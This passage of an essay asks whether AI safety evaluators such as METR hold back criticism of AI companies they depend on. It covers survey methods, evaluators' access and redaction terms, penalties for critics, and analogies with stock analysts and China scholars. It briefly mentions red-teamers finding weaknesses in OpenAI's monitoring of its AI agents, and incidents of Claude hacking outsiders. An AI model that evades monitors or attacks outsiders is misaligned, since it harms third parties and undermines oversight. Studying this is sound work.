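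This protection fails when someone gives the highest or lowest possible count. For example, a respondent in the treatment group who answers "five" has admitted to every statement, including the sensitive one. Researchers therefore include some ordinary statements that are true of nearly everyone and some that are true of hardly anyone. They also have to assume that respondents count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how people judge the others. A longer list might by itself affect the number people give.

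The main weakness is imprecision, because the ordinary statements add random variation and only half of the respondents see the sensitive one. If each group has 60 respondents and the counts in each have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/60 + 1/60) ≈ 0.18, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × 0.18, or about ±36 percentage points. The estimate of 40% would then have a range of 4% to 76%, which includes the 15% who admit it openly. Narrowing the margin to ±10 points would take almost 770 respondents in each group. If the survey allowed one answer per organization and forty organizations took part, the margin would be ±62 points.

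Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment that anyone had conducted up to the end of 2017. They found 487 and analysed the 264, from 92 papers, in which researchers expected people to overstate or understate something and had also asked about it directly. The difference between the direct answer and the list estimate measures how far people distort the direct answer. *Errata*, a later note of corrections to the article, lists ten misstated numbers and a faulty sentence in its text, but leaves its main table of results and its conclusions unchanged. The table includes these averages:

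| Subject | Direct answer minus list estimate, in percentage points (95% interval) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes, where researchers expected people to overstate it | +14 (7 to 21) | 21 |
| Attitudes to authoritarian regimes that researchers expected people to understate | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Having voted | +7 (−1 to 14) | 10 |
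| Racial prejudice | +4 (−2 to 9) | 9 |

Distortions were typically smaller than 10 points. Respondents seemed honest about their racial prejudices, which surprised Blair and colleagues. They warn that list experiments are too imprecise to rule out modest distortions, and that nobody knows the true figure for most topics.

Support for authoritarian regimes is the subject most like criticism of AI companies, because respondents may fear a powerful party that wants a particular answer. Dictators can punish critics far more severely than AI companies can, which suggests less self-censorship among safety organizations. On the other hand, a government is unlikely to notice one citizen among thousands in a survey, while an AI company deals with so few evaluators that it knows them all. A hidden share of around 10 percentage points would be a reasonable first guess, and 40 would be extraordinary,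 but a list experiment on a few dozen organizations couldn't distinguish the two.

A Kenyan survey that Blair and colleagues use as an illustration may be more relevant to AI safety than any of the averages. After the 2007 election, researchers asked 1,927 Kenyans about vote buying. When asked directly, about as many people admitted receiving money from a party or politician as the list experiment estimated. But clearly fewer admitted that the money had influenced their vote than the list experiment estimated. Evaluators might similarly be willing to disclose a company's payments or free model access but deny that this support affects what they publish.

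Researchers can make the method more precise. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists, and each group sees the sensitive statement in a different one. This halves the variance and would reduce the margin in the example from 36 points to about 25. Choosing the ordinary statements carefully can reduce the variance by another 40 to 55%. Even so, Blair and colleagues calculate that the standard method is about 14 times as variable as a direct question. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the direct question would probably have come closer to the truth, despite its bias.

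A secret ballot would suit a small field better. It hides who gave which answer without adding random variation, and if every organization votes, there is no sampling error. The directors of forty safety organizations could meet at a conference and mark on identical slips whether they had withheld a criticism in the past year, then answer the same question by a show of hands. If sixteen marked yes but only six raised their hands, at least ten would have hidden from the others that they had withheld a criticism, assuming everyone marked the slips honestly. A unanimous ballot would still reveal everyone's answer, and directors with the most to hide might not attend.

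Nobody seems to have published a survey of AI safety staff on whether they hold back criticism of AI companies, whether by secret ballot, list experiment or direct question.

### Comparing what organizations publish

Without a survey, an outsider can compare how an organization's published work treats a company it depends on with how it treats other companies. If an evaluator calls a late safety report a serious failure at one company and an understandable delay at its partner, fear is a plausible explanation.

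The companies may really differ, however. The partner may have had a better excuse, and the evaluator probably knows more about its partner than about other companies. Comparing two evaluators with opposite ties can help. Suppose evaluator X depends on company A, evaluator Y depends on company B, and both rate the severity of the companies' faults from 0 to 10. X gives A a 3 and B a 6, while Y gives A a 5 and B a 4. If the evaluators are equally lenient to their partners and otherwise use the same standards, each takes 2 points off its partner's score. The true scores are then 5 for A and 6 for B, so A is slightly better, but by less than X's scores suggest.

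To do this with real reports, someone would have to remove the companies' names and give the text to raters who don't know which evaluators depend on which companies. The method also fails when an evaluator hopes to work with every company, because the evaluator will be equally gentle with all of them. An evaluator that has noticed the problem might be harder on its partner to prove its independence.

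Another test is to compare what an organization says before and after it stops depending on a company, such as when a grant ends, a contract expires, or a researcher gives up hope of a job there. If the organization criticizes the company within weeks for things it had known about for a year, it was probably withholding that criticism. The test requires knowing when the organization learned of each fault, because one it discovered after the contract ended could not have been in its earlier reports.

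Often, though, the relationship ends because of a quarrel. A researcher whom a company has rejected may criticize it out of resentment, and an evaluator may have lost its contract because it had already become more critical. People who leave one circle also join another, whose members may expect them to speak harshly about the company. The clearest cases are relationships that end for an unrelated reason, for example because a company closes its testing programme to everyone or a grant reaches its scheduled end. Even then, an organization that hopes for another grant remains dependent.

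Comparing drafts with published reports comes closest to observing self-censorship as it happens. In the invented case, the comparison would show that the reviewer's paragraph about web search had been cut. But editors also cut paragraphs because they are wrong, dull or confidential, so the comparison needs a record of the reasons, and a frightened director may record an acceptable reason instead of the real one. Better evidence would be that, across many reports, organizations cut accurate criticisms of their partners more often than accurate criticisms of other companies. The reviewers could say whether they still believed what had been cut.

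Drafts can prove that an organization censored itself, but clean drafts don't rule it out, because a careful organization would leave few traces in them. Reviewers who have seen two paragraphs cut may not write a third, and people who expect outsiders to read their drafts will settle sensitive matters by phone.

### Signing on condition that others sign

An organizer can also use conditional signing, in which organizations sign confidentially and the organizer publishes the statement only once a set number have signed. This removes the risk of being one of a handful of exposed critics. It also helps with pluralistic ignorance, since the published list shows each organization that others shared its view.

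Suppose that 5 of 40 organizations would sign a statement whatever the others did, 20 would sign only if the list of signatories had at least 20 names, and 15 disagree with the statement. An open letter containing the statement would collect only 5 signatures, and outsiders would conclude that the field is mostly satisfied with the company. If the organizer instead promised to publish nothing until 20 had signed, 25 would sign. Kuran described this kind of sudden change, in which private opinion stays the same. The 20 additional signatures would show that disagreement with the text had not kept those organizations off the open letter.

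The 20 may have had motives other than fear, however. An organization might reasonably wait for a longer list because a letter with five names achieves little. Others might sign a popular letter they don't believe in because they would be embarrassed to be left off, which is preference falsification in the opposite direction. An organizer could separate some of these motives by offering a third version, in which the number of signatories is public but their names stay secret. Organizations that are afraid should prefer this version, while those that want to lend the letter their reputation should not.

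The scheme also depends on signers trusting the organizer, who holds a list of critics that a company might want. A neutral third party could keep the names instead and destroy them if fewer than 20 organizations signed. Outsiders would then learn only that the letter had too few signers, which could again mean either that the other organizations were afraid or that they disagreed with it.

### Tests that miss absorbed belief

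Comparisons of signed and anonymous answers, list experiments, secret ballots, drafts and conditional signing can reveal views that people hold but conceal. They can't show whether dependence has changed the views themselves, because people will also give a sincerely held view in a secret ballot. List experiments also don't hide answers from the respondents themselves, as Blair and colleagues point out. People who would rather not admit to themselves that they softened a report may leave the sensitive statement out of their count.

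Comparisons across companies and over time can pick up absorbed belief, because they measure how an organization judges a company rather than whether it means what it says. The explanations predict different combinations of results:

| Explanation for an evaluator's silence | Anonymous answers harsher than signed ones? | Easier on its partner than other evaluators are? | Change after the relationship ends |
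|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Yes | Yes | Quick |
| Strategic silence | Yes | Yes | Quick, if private persuasion ends too |
| Independent agreement | No | No | None |
| Absorbed belief | No | Yes | Slow, or none |

An evaluator that is lenient toward its partner company even in anonymous answers has probably either adopted the company's outlook or chosen the company because it already viewed it favorably. The evaluator's opinions from before the partnership would help distinguish between these explanations.

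An organization that stays silent out of fear looks almost the same as one that stays silent for strategic reasons, because both withhold a view they hold. To tell them apart, a company could credibly promise an evaluator continued access whatever it publishes, perhaps through a contract covering the next three models. An evaluator that had feared losing access should then become more outspoken about the models it has already tested, while one that kept quiet because it thinks private persuasion works better would have no reason to change.

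## Whether critics of AI companies lose access, money or jobs

A contract that guaranteed access would matter less if AI companies already tolerated criticism from organizations that depend on them. How much it matters depends on p, the chance of a penalty in the inequality V > p × L. No safety organization seems to have shown publicly that a frontier AI company cut off its access to models because of something it published. OpenAI has penalized critics in other ways, or threatened to. But few organizations have both depended on a company and criticized it sharply, so there is little evidence for estimating p.

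### METR's criticism of Anthropic

The evaluator METR has more to lose than most critics. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The paper lists fifteen evaluation reports. METR worked with the developer on twelve, and the other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download. If a company stopped cooperating, METR could still test that company's models after release, but it couldn't examine unreleased ones or see internal records.

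In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and promised another review if anything in the revision materially affected its opinions.

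Anthropic kept working with METR. The dated list in METR's *Updates* shows that by September METR had evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release. By 15 October, Anthropic had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools.

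METR published two criticisms of Anthropic that autumn. On 20 October it reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). Mowshowitz said the review questioned Anthropic's method but affirmed that the risk was low. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

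METR has reported no loss of access since either review, which is limited evidence that Anthropic tolerates an evaluator that doubts its reasoning. By 5 December the second criticism was only a month old. Dario Amodei had also publicly committed Anthropic in September to embedding evaluators and named METR as an example, so dropping METR at once would have been awkward. A smaller evaluator might have fared worse. In both autumn reviews, METR found fault with Anthropic's methods or thresholds but still accepted that the risk was low. Some forum writers think organizations can safely publish specific criticisms but not an overall verdict on a company, and METR's treatment is consistent with that view. Nobody has seen how Anthropic would react if the six people in its offices concluded that it should stop building more powerful models.

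METR's relationship with OpenAI is a weaker test of whether critics lose access. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Three weeks later METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. But OpenAI may have agreed to the exercise before the testimony, and the company benefits from learning about weaknesses it has to fix.

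### What companies can remove before publication

A company that can edit or block a review has less need to punish the evaluator afterwards. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That report assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The four companies had no right to approve it, but they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

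The terms also let any company withdraw without an announcement at any time before it approved the use of its information. A company that disliked what METR told it privately could therefore have left without readers learning that it had taken part.

METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims, which it described as "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR said it still stood by its conclusions.

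Most evidence for the fear view is testimony about unnamed colleagues, but here METR, an evaluator, describes its own conduct. Its account isn't quite an admission of self-censorship, since a careful editor would cut a weak and irrelevant claim about anyone, though perhaps less readily if no relationship was at stake. METR's reluctance to contest redactions comes closer, because it presumably thought some of them unnecessary and accepted them partly to keep the companies' cooperation. METR could fairly call that strategic silence, because there would have been no report without cooperation. Its decision to avoid comparisons also deprives outsiders of a way to check whether it treats some of its partners more gently than others.

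In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

The agreement for the six embedded employees gives Anthropic no veto. The company can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, according to a Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing what was removed.

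METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, unlike readers of the review in the invented case. But they can't judge that evidence for themselves, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

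### Other critics with something to lose

Critics have depended on AI companies for more than models. The table covers the clearer cases, including two people who worked inside OpenAI.

| Critic | What the critic could lose | Criticism | What followed | Penalty for the criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic's unreleased models and internal information | Doubts about its August risk report, autumn 2026 | No loss of access reported by 5 December | None known |
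| SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices | Money from an investor in Anthropic | Lowered Anthropic's score | The investor is still its main funder | None known |
| Nathan Calvin, AI safety advocate | A hearing from Anthropic's leaders | Nine complaints, October 2026 | A long public reply from Amodei | None known |
| Organizations whose leaders signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Donations from Anthropic's staff | A verdict that Anthropic is not safe, November 2026 | No loss reported by 5 December | Too early to tell |
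| PauseAI US | Grants from Coefficient Giving | Calls for a halt to AI development | No grant | Suspected by its leader, not shown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | OpenAI shares he had already earned | Refused to promise never to disparage OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI dropped its demand | Threat shown, never carried out |
| Helen Toner, former OpenAI board member | Her seat on the board | Co-wrote a paper that criticized OpenAI, 2023 | A complaint from its chief executive; she later left | Complaint shown, link to her departure not shown |

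SaferAI's case is more reassuring than its funding suggests. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), it lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings. SaferAI still ranked Anthropic first among the companies it rated, however, so the lower scores may not have harmed Tallinn's investment. Tallinn also gives heavily to AI safety and may prefer honest scores to flattering ones.

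Calvin had less to lose, because he works on AI policy for the nonprofit Encode, which doesn't need unreleased models. His complaints followed Anthropic's defence of a draft AI bill that had leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, had already promised to revise parts of the bill, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In the reply described earlier, Amodei treated several of Calvin's complaints, such as the one about computing deals, as ordinary business. He conceded other points, including one about a letter in which Anthropic had told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. He also wrote that the public benefits from "people whose job is to scrutinize the actions of frontier AI companies". The exchange was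 public, and a hostile answer would have embarrassed Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of how the company treats critics in private.

The organizations that signed the November statement issued the kind of verdict that METR has avoided, but most of them had no access that Anthropic could withdraw. Their main risk is losing donations from Anthropic's staff. Seventeen days passed between the statement and 5 December, too few to show how those donors will react.

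In 2025, during a lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project, and demanded private communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, while Encode's Nathan Calvin accused it of trying to intimidate them. The subpoenas show that a company can burden its critics with legal demands, but not that it withdraws access.

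OpenAI had earlier put its former employees' money at risk. Until May 2024 its exit papers asked people who left to promise never to disparage the company, and allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise. (Anthropic acknowledged that July that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden disparagement, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.)

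Toner's case is more directly about published criticism. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back a model. Altman complained to her about the damage, and she later accused him of lying to other board members to get her removed. She left the board a few weeks after the paper came out, but under the settlement that brought Altman back after the board had dismissed him.

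These incidents are weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an evaluator, because different managers and lawyers would decide. For the same reason, Anthropic's good treatment of METR wouldn't protect an evaluator that had angered OpenAI. The record contains little about Google and Meta beyond their part in METR's report on AI agents.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he published evidence that the generator could reproduce scenes from films. This is the clearest case of a critic losing access, but safety organizations don't depend on Midjourney, and the company could have argued that Southen broke its terms of use by generating the pictures.

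### Jobs and gifts that never arrive

Penalties for criticism are harder to detect in hiring and funding than in access. A researcher who hears nothing after applying for a job, or a nonprofit whose likely donor gives to someone else, has no earlier treatment to compare, unlike an evaluator that loses access it once had. Companies reject most applicants without giving useful reasons, and donors don't have to reply at all. Even the company might have no record of a penalty if an interviewer merely felt that an outspoken candidate would be hard to work with.

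Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is one of the most visible cases of a critic losing money, though he gave it up voluntarily. He left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios. Axios reported no retaliation. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His resignation post received more than 115 million views, and he may never learn which employers decided against him or became interested in him because of it.

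Funding figures are also hard to interpret. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, although it still spent $2.9 million that year. Nothing connects the fall to anything Redwood had published. The tax filing doesn't name the donors who stopped giving, and the figures would look much the same if Redwood had booked a large grant in one year and spent it over several.

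METR, by contrast, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it published its two criticisms of Anthropic after that, and it refuses money from AI companies, so its fundraising is little evidence that an organization hoping for gifts from Anthropic's employees could criticize the company without losing them.

A few people describe consequences far worse than missing out on a grant. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide for people in conflict with AI companies, reports that the leader of one of them made a veiled threat, warning that others might do unpredictable things to the guide's writer out of love for the company. The guide also says that large law firms refused the writer's case because an executive had consulted each of them first, creating a conflict of interest. It doesn't name the company, so nobody can check the story or ask for the company's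 side. The story may still raise a frightened reader's estimate of p.

### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose that twelve critics depended on AI companies and none of them suffered for speaking. If each had the same independent chance p of a penalty, the chance that all twelve escaped would be (1 − p)¹². Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

If none of twelve critics suffered a loss, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. The evaluator in the invented case should publish its paragraph on web search only if the risk is below 10%, and establishing that would take 29 critics without a loss. The organizations considering the joint letter needed a risk below 0.1%, which would take nearly 3,000 such critics to establish.

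The record contains fewer than twelve independent cases. METR has criticized Anthropic more than once, but it counts as one critic because Anthropic was deciding about its relationship with METR each time.

Critics are also self-selected, so what happens to them can understate the risk to organizations that stay silent. Suppose 100 organizations each know their own risk of being penalized for criticizing a company. Twenty face a risk of 2%, because the company needs them or has nothing to take away, and eighty face a risk of 30%. If each publishes criticism only when its risk is below 10%, only the first twenty will publish. There is about a two in three chance that none of them is penalized, since 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, and outsiders would then see no penalties at all. Yet the average risk for all 100 organizations is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30%, or 24.4%, so the lack of penalties would not show that the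 other eighty could safely publish.

Altman may well have been right that OpenAI never took back anyone's earned shares, because employees who signed the promise not to criticize the company gave it no reason to. If so, a count of confiscated shares would be zero even if the threat of losing them had silenced everyone who left.

Hidden penalties weaken the evidence further. Even with no visible losses among twelve critics, the rate of visible losses could be 22%. If outsiders learn of only one lost job or donation in five, that figure has to be multiplied by five, which gives more than 100%, so the twelve cases wouldn't rule out any true rate. They would be equally compatible with a rate of zero, so the lack of visible cases doesn't support the belief that Anthropic's staff punish critics through their donations.

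### Why a company might tolerate critics

AI companies have reasons to leave their critics alone. Punishing a critic can attract more attention than the criticism did, as OpenAI found when its exit terms for departing employees became public. Such a story would probably hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, because Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes safety seriously. Its employees might also object, since many have friends at the organizations it would be punishing.

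A company also needs evaluators whom outsiders believe. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Those reports would persuade few people if everyone expected them to be favorable. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to be experts, to be independent of the company and to hold none of its shares. Few organizations can assess the most advanced models, which gives METR some bargaining power. That power may shrink, because Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face, and a company with several evaluators can more easily drop one.

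Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the comparison fails for the fear of losing access, because a bank can't remove its examiners for writing a harsh report.

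The law gives evaluators little protection. As of mid-2026, AI companies had no legal obligation to give outside organizations the access they need to test models for safety, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but a company can comply by reporting that none were. The same law protects some of a company's own employees from retaliation when they report serious dangers, but it doesn't protect an evaluator's staff. In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to powerful general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. Those experts wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill, but a nonprofit can take this role only if the Commission appoints it.

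Voluntary promises also leave critical evaluators unprotected. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge and still replace a critical evaluator with a milder one.

A law requiring AI companies to hire evaluators could increase the pressure on evaluators to be mild if the companies chose them. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the US Commerce Department could cite an independent evaluator's assessment when asking a court to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz objects that the company would pick the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Because a harsh finding could then get an entire product blocked, the company would have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator than it has now.

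Cimino has said Anthropic will revise the bill to clarify that states can set standards for independent evaluators. By 15 December, the company aims to propose ways for governments to help fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence, according to EconoTimes. Who can dismiss an evaluator will matter most to those afraid of losing access.

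## What happened to dependent critics in other fields

AI companies have worked with outside evaluators for only a few years, and too few evaluators have sharply criticized them to show what happens to those who do. Other fields have much longer records. Stock analysts need the goodwill of the managers whose companies they rate, foreign scholars of China need visas and access to archives, and many charities depend on grants from governments whose policies they dislike. Researchers have asked whether people in these positions criticize less than they otherwise would, and whether they suffer for it when they do.

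### Stock analysts

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and advise clients to buy, hold or sell the shares. They learn a lot from the companies' managers, who can return an analyst's call or ignore it. An analyst who publishes a "sell" rating is therefore in much the same position as an evaluator who publishes a harsh review. Lawrence Brown and three colleagues surveyed 365 analysts and interviewed 18 for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015). The analysts rated private contact with management more useful than their own primary research or a company's recent financial filings.

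Outsiders can't see which analysts a company's managers talk to, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for signs of those conversations in the analysts' forecasts. Suppose two analysts' forecasts of a company's quarterly earnings have each been off by 5 cents a share, which is about average. One analyst then rates the shares a "buy" and the other a "sell". If the first analyst's forecasts are now off by 4 cents and the second's by 6, while the average stays at 5, the managers may be telling the first analyst more.

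*Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (University of Washington, 2006) describes a study of roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. Analysts who made more favourable recommendations improved their accuracy relative to competitors more than those who made less favourable ones. This fits the suspicion that managers give more information to analysts who praise their companies, although analysts may also study a company harder when they like it.

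About four-fifths of that period came before October 2000, when a US rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, began to bar companies from giving important information to selected analysts without publishing it. Access still had value after the rule. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Markov, Subasi and colleagues, 2014) studied brokers that host investor conferences where a company's managers appear. After the rule, the conference hosts' analysts still made more accurate forecasts than analysts at other firms, and share prices moved more when the hosts' analysts changed a recommendation.

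Managers could also still choose who asked questions on earnings calls, where they discuss quarterly results. *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls* (Mayew, 2008) used transcripts of US calls from 2002 to 2005 and found that analysts with more favourable current recommendations were more likely to ask a question, while analysts who had downgraded a company tended to lose access on its calls. Asking is useful even though everyone on the call hears the answer, because the analyst who asked can combine it with private research that competitors don't have. In 2002 the bank analyst Mike Mayo suggested to a US Senate committee that managers could handicap an analyst by denying access to calls.

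An evaluator's questions to an AI company are valuable for the same reason. Without Anthropic's answers, METR's review in May 2026 would probably have been weaker, even with the same documents. If a law made AI companies give every evaluator the same documents, the companies could therefore still easily favour friendly evaluators when answering questions.

Managers may have most reason to choose friendly questioners when they have bad news. *Playing Favorites*, a study of earnings calls, found that companies that called disproportionately on optimistic analysts tended to perform worse afterwards. It gives the example of Sealed Air, which let only a select few of the eleven analysts covering it take part in its April 2007 call. If AI companies behave similarly, it would be a warning sign when one replaces a tough evaluator with a milder one shortly before releasing a model.

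Penalties of this kind vary in degree, and the person penalized may not notice them. Suppose a company takes a question from a favourable analyst on 55% of its calls and from an unfavourable one on 50%. An analyst who follows the company for ten years will hear forty calls, far too few to reveal the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need nearly 1,600 calls for each type of analyst. No evaluator has a record that long, so an AI company could answer a critic's questions slightly later and less fully without the critic being able to prove it.

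These studies show that analysts have good reason to be afraid, but don't measure how much criticism analysts hold back. Analysts have long issued far more "buy" ratings than "sell" ratings, which is consistent with self-censorship. But the imbalance could also arise because analysts tend to stop covering companies they dislike, and because the banks that employ them may hope to sell other services to the companies they cover.

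Analysts also gain something from bluntness. Brown's respondents said that forecasts and recommendations well below the consensus often raised their credibility with the investors who use their research. These investors lose money if an analyst flatters a bad company, so they strongly want candour, and they have some power to reward it. The people an AI evaluator's report protects mostly don't know the evaluator exists. If it loses access for being blunt, it has to hope that its donors will make up the loss.

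### China scholars

Perry Link's account of foreign scholars who feared the Chinese government rested mostly on stories from his own circle. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) provides quantitative data from an online survey. In May and June 2018, Greitens and Truex invited 1,967 social scientists and historians who study China and work in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Hong Kong, and received 562 complete responses. The questions covered 13 kinds of interference in the previous ten years and what the scholars did to avoid trouble.

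| What scholars reported | Share |
|---|---|
| An archive refused them access or materials (among those who use archives) | 26% |
| Someone contacted a Chinese colleague or friend about their work | 12% |
| Chinese authorities questioned them | 9% |
| They had difficulty getting a visa | 5% |
| They believed China had banned them | 2% |
| They considered their own research at least somewhat sensitive | 67% |
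| They agreed that self-censorship is a problem in the field | 70% |
| They had described a project differently while in China | 49% |
| They had moved a project towards something less sensitive | 24% |
| They had dropped a project because it was too sensitive | 16% |

The scholars' fear seems much larger than the danger. Most had experienced none of the 13 kinds of interference, and 68% had never received any direct sign from the government that their work was sensitive. But the question about self-censorship was about the field as a whole, so the 70% includes people who think only others do it. On another question, about 16% said they had dropped a project, while 33% knew somebody who had. Several respondents may have been thinking of the same colleague, so the difference doesn't show that people were hiding their own caution.

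The low rates of punishment don't show that the fear was excessive either. Twelve of the 562 scholars (2.1%) believed China had banned them, but a scholar deciding whether to publish something needs to know how often the government bans people who publish such work. Suppose only 60 of the scholars had ever published work that angered the authorities, and all twelve banned scholars were among them. The risk among those 60 would then be 20%, almost ten times the average. The banned scholars reported working on subjects such as human rights, Tibet, Taiwan and elite politics, which suggests that their risk was above average, though many others had studied sensitive subjects without trouble. An evaluator has the same problem if it estimates p from the experience of organizations that have published only mild criticism.

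*Teaching Chinese Politics in the New Cold War*, a later survey of university teachers, found a similar gap. Only four respondents believed that students had reported them to Chinese officials. The paper warns against concluding that the scholars are irrational and, like Link, points to the government's ambiguity.

Some of the scholars in Greitens and Truex's survey were never explicitly refused. The consulate just didn't issue the visa, or the archivist said the documents were away for digitization. One respondent noted that this let a scholar reapply without having to declare an earlier denial. But the scholar also couldn't be sure that the research was the reason. Similarly, an evaluator that an AI company doesn't choose for its next model can't be sure that its earlier work was the reason.

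Greitens and Truex suspect that mild penalties may silence people more effectively than harsh ones. A scholar whose visa is delayed has a reason to be careful next time, whereas a banned scholar may suffer badly but has nothing more to lose by speaking. Similarly, an AI company that wanted to keep an evaluator quiet would do better to delay the evaluator's access than to end it.

The scholars differed about what counts as self-censorship. All of them objected to changing research findings to please the Chinese government, but many saw nothing wrong with declining to write critical newspaper articles, especially on subjects outside their expertise. Evaluators may similarly think it wrong to hide specific faults but acceptable to withhold an overall verdict on a company. Public commentary on the Communist Party is optional for a scholar of the Tang dynasty, but it is less clear that a verdict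 is optional for an organization that exists to tell the public whether AI companies are acting safely.

Many scholars also kept quiet to protect people in China who had helped them and couldn't leave. This motive doesn't fit easily under fear or agreement. An evaluator might likewise keep quiet to protect a company employee who had been franker in a meeting than the managers would have liked.

Only 20% of the scholars called pressure from China very important for their research and publications, compared with 35% for funding and 41% for the demands of their discipline, such as getting tenure. If AI evaluators are similar, concerns about funding may affect what they write more than the fear of losing access to the next model.

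The pandemic halted research in China in 2020, and Truex later wrote in *Researching China in Hard Times* that this had cut short the survey's "shelf life". *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites his view that sustained fieldwork has been nearly impossible since then. A scholar who in 2018 expected much worse treatment than the previous ten years justified would have looked anxious at the time. A few years later the expectation would have looked sensible, though partly because of the pandemic. An AI company's tolerance of critics could change faster than a government's, since a new chief executive, a lawsuit or a stock market listing might be enough to change it. An evaluator could then infer little from the company's good treatment of earlier critics.

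### Charities and their government funders

Many American charities depend on public money and also try to influence public policy. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) found that this funding generally doesn't make them less politically active.

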